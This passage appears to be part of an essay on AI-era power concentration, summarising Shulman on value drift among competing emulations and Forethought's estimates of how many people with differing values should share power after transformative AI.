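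Competition could make value drift systematic. Shulman warns that emulations under intense competition might have to accept alterations that raise their productivity, even if the alterations risk insanity or a change of values. A singleton that copied the winners of its contests and deleted the losers would select for whatever traits help agents win, which might include a love of winning. The copies' values would then change without anyone reflecting on them or choosing the change.

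Shulman describes another arrangement, which avoids some of these problems. Two nations that don't trust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism, could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. Every member could raise the alarm separately, and the nations could regularly return all of them to their saved states so that neither side learned the other's secrets. The teams would include members with different values, even though each lineage kept its own. Several lineages could combine in this way to form a singleton. Their values would have to differ from the start rather than through drift, so the singleton would not have a single designer's values.

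### The case for keeping different values

*The value of moral diversity*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers how much diversity of values would be best. Its rough estimate is that between 10,000 and a million people should share power after AI has transformed the world, if they differ as much as people chosen at random.

Part of the argument is that each additional powerholder is another chance to get someone with the right values. Suppose most powerholders care little about distant galaxies, but one in 10,000 would use them according to the correct moral view, and another one in 10,000 wants them for something incompatible. The two kinds divide the galaxies in proportion to their numbers. With one powerholder, the expected share of the possible value is 0.01 per cent. It rises to about 1 per cent with a hundred powerholders, 43 per cent with 10,000 and almost 50 per cent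 with a million, after which adding more hardly helps.

A million copies of one powerholder would count as one chance in this model, so their expected share would still be 0.01 per cent. This is the same problem as with correlated errors, except that the values are correlated instead of the estimates.

Different people can also bargain. Suppose each powerholder mostly wants to fund a private project, but there is also a good they all value, and each considers a pound spent on it worth a thousandth as much as a pound spent on their own project. No one would fund the common good on their own, but a deal in which everyone contributes becomes worthwhile with at least a thousand people. Copies that want the same private project don't need such a deal, and can spend everything on that project, however peculiar it is to the person they came from.

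Forethought also expects powerholders to think better about their values if they meet equals who disagree with them. A lone dictator may hear only from people who depend on him. Someone with rare values may also notice a kind of good that others had missed. Most of the benefit of exposure to disagreement would come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred, as long as they talk to each other.

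Adding people also adds danger if a single powerholder could destroy everything of value, because each new person might be willing to do it. If one person in a million were willing, the chance of having no such person would be 99 per cent among 10,000 people but 37 per cent among a million. In the earlier example, that would lower the expected share of value from 43 per cent to about 18. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one actor could do so much damage, and calls its estimate of how common such people are a wild guess. Diversity also makes conflict more likely and agreement harder.

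Forethought acknowledges that all these figures are very uncertain. Its models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the possibility that the people who seize power are worse than average, and it thinks the best number is probably higher than they suggest. The models also assume that there is a correct moral view and that people differ in how close they come to it. Someone who thought the designer's values were already right would see much less reason to let anyone else share power.

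A single powerholder might try to do without real opponents. Forethought describes "superreflectors", who would tell their AI systems to build the strongest case for every known set of values and to invent millions of new ones. It expects one superreflector to provide all the benefit of having people who hold rare values argue for them. Mill would have doubted this because the AI systems would not believe what they were arguing, but a ruler who sincerely wanted to find mistakes might still learn a good deal from them. Forethought guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 powerholders would be a superreflector. With one designer, whether values are reconsidered depends on whether that person is a superreflector, because the copies would inherit the designer's willingness to reconsider, or the lack of it.
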